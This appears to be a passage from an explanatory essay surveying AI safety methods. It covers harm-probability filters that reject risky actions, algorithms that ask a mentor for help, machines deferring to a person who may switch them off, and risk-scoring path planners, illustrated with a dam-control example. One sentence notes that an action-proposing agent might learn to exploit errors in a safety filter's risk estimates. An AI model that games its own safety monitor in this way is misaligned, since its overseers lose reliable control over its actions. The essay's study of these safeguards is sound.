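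Bengio and colleagues prove that the method is safe if α is small enough. Let P(i*) be the prior probability of the true hypothesis, and let δ be the chance of failure that the designers will accept. Their Proposition 4.5 states that if α < δ × P(i*), then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every action at every step:

P(H = 1 | Z, x, τ*) ≤ max P(H = 1 | Z, x, τᵢ), taken over every hypothesis i that the program has kept

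Here H = 1 means that harm occurs, Z is the evidence so far, x is the situation and the proposed action, τ* is the true hypothesis and τᵢ is hypothesis i. In words, the true chance of harm is never higher than the highest estimate among the hypotheses the program has kept.

The proof relies on the fact that evidence rarely makes the true hypothesis look much less likely. The chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If it never falls that far, it always stays above α, so the program keeps the true hypothesis. The highest estimate is then at least as high as the true hypothesis's estimate. The observations needn't be independent, so the proof still applies when a program's actions affect what it observes next.

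If the three riverbed hypotheses began with equal probabilities and the designers wanted to be 90 per cent sure of the bound, α would have to be below 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.033. The program would then keep the hypothesis that the riverbed is undermined and reject the release.

The proof assumes that the true hypothesis has a positive prior probability. The guarantee therefore covers hypotheses that the designers thought unlikely, but not ones they left out. If the riverbed is in a fourth condition that nobody put on the list, the guarantee doesn't apply, however small α is.

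Keeping several hypotheses also helps when the program's records might be wrong. Suppose it learns about flooding from a gauge in the hamlet. "The hamlet floods" and "the gauge shows a flood" fit the evidence equally well while the gauge works, but their predictions differ for an action that would flood the hamlet and wash the gauge away. A program that keeps both hypotheses will reject that action, whereas one that keeps only the gauge hypothesis may allow it.

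### An experiment with exploding levers

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a program that chooses among ten levers, like those on slot machines. Each lever has its own combination of ten possible features, which the program can see. A lever's average reward is the number of its features that are on a list hidden from the program, and each actual reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. If a single reward is too high, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the levers with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts up to 25 steps.

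The program favors levers with high expected rewards, but a filter can stop it from pulling them. The experiment compared four filters over 10,000 episodes, with various limits on the chance of an explosion.

| Filter | It rejects a lever if the limit is below |
|---|---|
| Plausible set (Proposition 4.5) | The highest estimate among the hypotheses it has kept |
| Single cautious hypothesis | The estimate of the hypothesis with the highest product of probability and estimated harm |
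| Average | The average estimate, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis |
| Cheating filter | The true chance of an explosion, which a real program couldn't know |

With a strict limit, the cheating filter prevented almost all explosions. With a limit of 10 per cent, explosions were common even though the filter used the true risks. If every action had a 10 per cent risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the limit for each step would have to be about 0.2 per cent.

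The plausible-set filter's results depended heavily on α. With α near 1, it kept few hypotheses and rarely rejected a lever, so explosions were frequent. Allowing more levers increased the program's reward up to a point, but under the 10 per cent limit, it eventually lost more from early explosions than it gained from better levers. With α near 0, the filter rejected almost everything, even under a loose limit, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the averaging filter, but sometimes had both more explosions and less reward. The single cautious hypothesis was about as restrictive as a very small α.

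The 1,024 possible hidden lists are all equally likely at the start, so being 95 per cent sure of the bound requires an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. A filter with so small an α will probably reject nearly every lever, which makes the guarantee hard to rely on. If α is above about 0.001, the proposition guarantees nothing.

In a separate test with randomly chosen levers, the filter overestimated the risk much more often than the proposition guarantees. But when α was large, it usually underestimated the risk of levers with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, and its good overall result came from the less dangerous levers. Anyone testing such a filter should therefore check its estimates for dangerous actions separately. A program that considers many actions is also likely to find one whose harm it has greatly underestimated. A related problem, which Bengio and colleagues list as unsolved,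 is that the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit errors in the risk estimates.

### When the filter rejects everything

If the filter rejected all ten levers, the episode ended and the program lost only the rewards it might still have earned. The designers of a dam's control program can't assume that stopping is safe, because a program that rejected every action would leave the gates shut, with an expected loss of 40.

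Even a program with all the facts might have to reject some harmless actions. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves this for language models that can produce any finite text. If no algorithm can decide whether a text breaks a given rule, then a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof doesn't show how often a filter would block permitted texts in practice.

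Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a filter for an AI system's answers. Before answering, the system estimates the chance of harm if it gives the answer and if it withholds it. It converts each chance p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if giving it would raise the log-odds by at least a set amount. A threshold of 0.7, for example, corresponds to roughly doubling the odds of harm, as when the chance rises from 1 to 2 per cent or from 40 to 57 per cent. Because many small increases can add up, the paper also sets a limit for the system's whole period of use. It assumes, but does not prove, that a system with honest estimates would stay within that limit.

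Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison treats withholding as the cautious choice. They say that when withholding is risky, the threshold needs a separate analysis, and a system that takes actions needs a conservative default. They don't say how to choose that default.

The dam case shows why this is difficult. The filter treats harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and the designers decide what counts. If they count the destruction of anyone's home, opening the spillway is certain to do harm, while doing nothing has a 40 per cent chance. The filter would then reject the spillway, which causes a loss of 10, and allow doing nothing, which has an expected loss of 40. If they count only losses above 20 units, the chance of harm is zero for the spillway, 40 per cent for doing nothing and 70 per cent for the unassessed upstream release. The filter now allows the spillway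 and rejects the release. But it would treat a loss of 10 the same as a loss of 2, so the program would need another way to choose between actions that both pass.

The program's fallback option seems to be the best default, even if it does some harm. Before using it, the program should check whether it has time to assess another option or ask somebody.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

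Most learning algorithms try everything and learn from their mistakes. This fails if a single mistake can be catastrophic, because an untried action could turn out very well or disastrously. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a program that can ask a mentor instead. At each step, the program either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what he would do.

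Work in this field usually aims for a low average rate of mistakes, but over a long enough run, even a low rate of catastrophes makes at least one almost certain. Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, which gives the chance of avoiding it altogether.

"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, a program must either keep asking a mentor for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But the paper also describes a program that succeeds if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting where no mistake is catastrophic. As the planned run gets longer, the program's total extra risk compared with the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero.

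*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to programs that must also do something useful. It compares the program's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Many earlier studies compared the two only in situations the program had already reached. By that standard, a program trapped in a permanently bad situation would count as a success, because nothing it did there could make any difference.

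The program decides whether to ask as follows:

1. It works out what its ordinary learning method would do in the present situation.
2. It searches its earlier requests for help for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If that situation is similar enough, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and copies him.

The algorithm also sometimes asks for help at random, to improve its ordinary method. Suppose a dam's control program is about to open gate 3 with the water at 41 metres. If the engineer once opened gate 3 in similar weather with the water at 40.9 metres, the program can go ahead. If it has only recorded her opening gate 2, it has to ask.

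This works only if an action that is safe in one situation is almost as safe in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in situation s, and let π(s) be the mentor's action there. For any two situations s and s′,

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

where L is a fixed number that the program doesn't need to know. Their example is a spot on an X-ray, where 3 and 3.1 millimetres usually mean much the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a good measure of similarity would have to put the two spots far apart.

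How often the program must ask depends on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. With n numbers and T steps, the proven limit on its requests grows roughly in proportion to T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). The limit on how far its total reward falls short of the mentor's grows at about the same rate. Leaving out constant factors, this gives the following shares.

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps on which it asks, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 10% |
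|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10 thousand |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10 billion trillion |

These are upper limits, so the true shares could be much lower, but the pattern is a problem for any program that must track a river, the weather and a dozen gates. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They think it would need far less help if it started with a collection of past examples. It also needs a perfect measure of similarity, and recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem.

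The guarantee assumes that the mentor always answers in time, which may not be true while a reservoir is rising. The program is also only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor, so if the engineer has never seen such a flood either, asking her may not help much. A program that copies her will open the spillway whenever she would, even if she has never looked into the upstream release, and it won't learn whether a gentler option exists.

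### When deferring is the best choice

A program that has enough information to act may still do better by letting a person decide. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyses a machine that has found a possible improvement on what a person would otherwise do. The machine can make the change, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either allows the change or switches the machine off. It tries to do what she would prefer, but has to infer her preferences from her past choices.

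| | The machine is certain what she prefers | The machine is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She never makes mistakes | Deferring is as good as its best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| She sometimes makes mistakes | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if her knowledge is worth more than her mistakes cost |

If asking for help has a downside, a machine that is certain should never ask, and an uncertain one should ask only if the expected benefit outweighs the downside.

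The same calculation works when a person has information that the program lacks. Suppose an engineer knows whether the upstream release would cause a loss of 2 or 30, and asking her adds a loss of 1. If she never makes mistakes, asking her has an expected loss of 8.6, the same as the assessment, compared with 10 for opening the spillway immediately. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, the expected loss rises to 8.6 + 16.4e, so the program should ask her only if e is below about 8.5 per cent. Errors cause smaller losses in Benavoli and colleagues' model, because people in that model are most likely to choose wrongly when two options are almost equally good.

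Benavoli and colleagues point out that their conclusion is the same when a machine is certain but wrong, because the machine decides by what it believes. In 1,000 simulations, they gave a machine 30 of a person's somewhat unreliable choices and compared four ways of inferring her preferences. The method that produced only a single best estimate never led the machine to defer. The other three tracked uncertainty and led to similar decisions, although two of them used rough approximations. The researchers conclude that machines should estimate their uncertainty, even if imperfectly.

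The way people train a machine can also make it less likely to defer. Someone forced to choose between two options she can't compare may not always pick the same one. The machine will then rate her as unreliable, which weakens the case for asking her. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people answer that they can't compare the options.

In this model, though, the machine serves only the person it asks. A control program that deferred to the dam's operator would follow the operator's preferences, which might be very different from those of the people whose homes were at risk.

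### Scoring many paths by risk

An automated vehicle that is overtaking has no time to ask for help, and stopping might cause an accident. Planners for such vehicles usually generate many possible paths, estimate the risk of each and choose one.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, define the risk to each road user as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their planner sorts the paths into four levels of validity, partly according to whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and takes the lowest-cost path from the best level that isn't empty. The cost combines risk, comfort and progress for valid paths, but includes only risk if no path is valid.

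The car therefore always has something to do, which the exploding-lever filter doesn't guarantee. It also avoids the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot forbidden to take any risk never moves, much like someone who obeys a moral constraint against every risk of harm. Besides minimising total risk, the planner considers how equally the risk is shared, how bad the worst possible injury would be, and whether somebody created the danger by breaking traffic rules.

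Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's own point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may know exactly where both vehicles are going while the other driver doesn't know it is there. They simulated 683 traffic scenarios with planners that minimised the car's own risk, the risk to others as seen from their positions, or the average of the two. Compared with minimising only the car's risk, minimising the average raised that risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Minimising only the risk to others gave the highest total risk, because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer.

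These figures depend on two simplifications. The other road users didn't react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain those road users were about its movements. But the results show that a planner can choose the option with the least risk by its own measure and still leave other people in more danger than necessary.

*Predictive Risk Analysis and Safe Trajectory Planning for Intelligent and Connected Vehicles* (2025) describes a planner that divides each path into slices and works out a suitable speed for each slice from the risk around it. The lowest of these speeds applies to the whole path, and the car takes the path with the highest speed, so one dangerous slice makes a path less likely to be chosen.

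The planner in *CorrRisk-WM* (2026) scores each path by its risk, meaning how close the most threatening road user is likely to come, subtracts credit for progress, adds a penalty for ending up too far to one side, and picks the path with the lowest score. It rescales these quantities relative to the other candidates, so its choice could depend on paths it would never take. As an invented example, suppose it rescales each quantity so that the lowest value among the candidates becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and the score is risk minus 0.8 times progress.

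| Path | Risk | Progress | Score with two paths | Score with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.1% | 5 metres | 0 | 0 |
| Fast | 0.2% | 10 metres | 0.2 | −0.69 |
| Reckless | 1% | 10 metres | (not included) | 0.2 |

When the car has only a careful path and a fast path to choose from, it takes the careful one. Adding a reckless path makes the difference in risk between the first two look small, so the car switches to the fast one. Minimax regret has the same fault, which designers could avoid by measuring risk on a fixed scale.

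*RiskWorld* (2026) describes a planner that chooses among candidate paths by predicting where surrounding vehicles could collide with the car. Its average collision rate was 0.09 per cent, compared with 0.12 per cent for another method of selecting paths. Increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 24 raised the total computing time only from 44.16 to 45.20 milliseconds.

Unlike Pandora or the engineer, such a planner can evaluate another option in almost no time once the option is on the list. But that time doesn't include generating the paths, and the planner can't choose a safe path it never generates. When Geisslinger and colleagues' planner accepts a path above the maximum risk because there is no valid alternative, it has only established that none of the paths it generated is valid. If it can generate more in time, it should do so before accepting that risk on other people's behalf.
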